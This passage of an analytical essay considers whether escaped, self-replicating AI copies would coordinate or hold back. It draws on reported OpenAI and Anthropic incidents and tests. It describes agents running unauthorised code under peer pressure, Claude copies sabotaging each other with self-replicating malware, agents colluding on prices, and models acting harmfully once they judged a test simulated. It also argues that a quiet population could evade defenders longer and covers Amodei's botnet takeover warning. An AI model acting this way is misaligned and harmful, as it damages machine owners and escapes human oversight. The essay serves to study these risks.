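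Lineages that spread in different ways would be partly protected from measures taken against each other. Blocking one replicator's messages may leave the others untouched, but replacing a television box's software removes every replicator on it. A general alarm would also probably make owners and internet providers check everything more closely.

### Whether copies could coordinate

Copies could solve this problem if they agreed to stay quiet and could make each other comply. OpenAI's agents developed some of the coordination this would require. They divided up work, recognised "owners" of shared projects and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes a separate episode in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left roughly 18,000 posts under more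 than 3,700 names on a little-used German programmers' wiki. If agents can meet on almost any website they can write to, losing access to one will not keep them apart for long.

The agents' rules did not always work. On the Hugging Face servers, one agent's programs kept blocking another group's queue despite requests to pause. Peer pressure can also break restraint as well as enforce it. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on a system outside its task, a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

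Anthropic's August experiments are closer to a fight over a host. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of rewriting a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and used self-replicating malware, some of it disguised as another copy's work. Botnet operators who evict a rival may reduce the load on the host, but the copies' fight disrupted the machine they all needed.

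How the fight ended depended on the model. Over 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply bring better cooperation. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic argues that coordination does not emerge naturally as individual models improve.

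Copies of an AI could in principle hold back without an agreement if each knows that the others reason as it does, and so infers that if it overuses a shared resource, they all will. In Anthropic's tests, similarity mostly had the opposite effect. Agents that shared a limited job queue, with no other way to coordinate, all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. In a repeated game where mutual cooperation would have given the best result, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment.

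Agents did much better at fixing prices. When acting as rival sellers, they began to collude almost immediately if they had a private channel, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even without one. Prices are easy to see, so each seller could tell at once whether the others were keeping to the arrangement. Hidden copies on millions of machines would find it much harder to check whether the others were showing restraint. Monitoring one another would also create traffic, and defenders could discover a shared channel. OpenAI's agents left more than 70,000 messages and files that investigators could read.

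### What the tests leave out

How these agents treated their hosts did not affect whether they survived. Most of the tests lasted hours or days, and people supplied the computers. In a rogue population, copies would be removed and replaced over months. That might teach the copies to be careful or weed out the careless ones, but the tests could not show either effect.

The goals were also unusual, because the models had been told to attack something as part of a hacking exercise, and both companies had reduced their safeguards. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded it. If that is right, their conduct shows what training produces under those conditions but is a poor guide to what an AI would do with goals of its own. A replicator would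 still keep its training, though, including any bad habits.

The results are also hard to interpret because the newer models in Anthropic's replication tests took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might persuade themselves that it was another test, as Mythos 5 did.

Rare behaviour may matter more outside the laboratory than inside it, because a rogue population would descend from whichever copy got out, however untypical. Its conduct could be very different from the average that developers measure. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity. That is reassuring about ordinary use, although most of those runs probably had neither the opportunity nor a reason to attack anyone.

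### Whether restraint would be good news

A restrained population does less damage to each host per day and gives people more time to find it before anything irreversible happens. It may also stay hidden longer and infect more machines.

Zhou and Freeman's expected range includes the number of infected machines doubling every three days. At that rate, the total harm so far also roughly doubles every three days. Halving the harm to each machine therefore doesn't reduce the total harm before discovery if it delays discovery by more than three days, and neither does cutting it to a tenth if the delay is more than about ten days. The delay also leaves people with many more copies of the replicator to remove.

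Restraint has less of an advantage if it slows the spread. A replicator that used half as much of each host might take six days to double instead of three. After 60 days in hiding, it would be no larger than a faster one discovered after 30. Growth also stops when vulnerable machines run out, and from then on each extra day of hiding adds a fixed amount of harm rather than multiplying it.

The copies' later behavior matters more than either calculation. A large hidden population might be a tolerable nuisance for years if its only goal were to sell proxy traffic, but it would be far more dangerous if it were waiting for a chance to attack. Even finding a harmless copy would be a reason to look for others.

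Reckless AI at least gives defenders early warning. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to delay training runs and tighten security before anyone had suffered catastrophic harm. An AI that had kept its traffic low and left Hugging Face alone might have used OpenAI's servers for longer.

### Amodei's warning of a persistent botnet

The breach also prompted the best-known warning about rogue AI populations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. According to Franzen, Amodei worried that a similar swarm might be able to seize the whole internet through "a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

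Malware that does enormous damage does not usually persist. If a botnet crashed banks and power grids, every government would try to remove it, and it would survive only if they failed. They are more likely to fail if every copy of the AI carries its own weights. A botnet could also do enormous damage and persist if the damage fell on people whose machines are not infected, as it did with the 911 S5 network.

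Many security specialists were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and said such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality. The researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told the Associated Press that the Hugging Face hack was an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue.

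Anthropic's October experiments partly answered the demand for details. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes them as apparently the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might arise, but notes that they did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in them. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain.

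The critics have a strong case about the entire internet, but a botnet could do serious harm with far less of it. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. An escape caused by negligence is not much comfort either, since the AI can still copy itself afterwards.

Amodei's prediction is for March to September 2027. He predicted what AI might be capable of, not what it would do, so a year without visible damage from rogue AI would not prove him wrong. Such a year would be evidence that no reckless AI population able to spread had already escaped, because the damage would be hard to miss, but it would be much weaker evidence against a restrained population.
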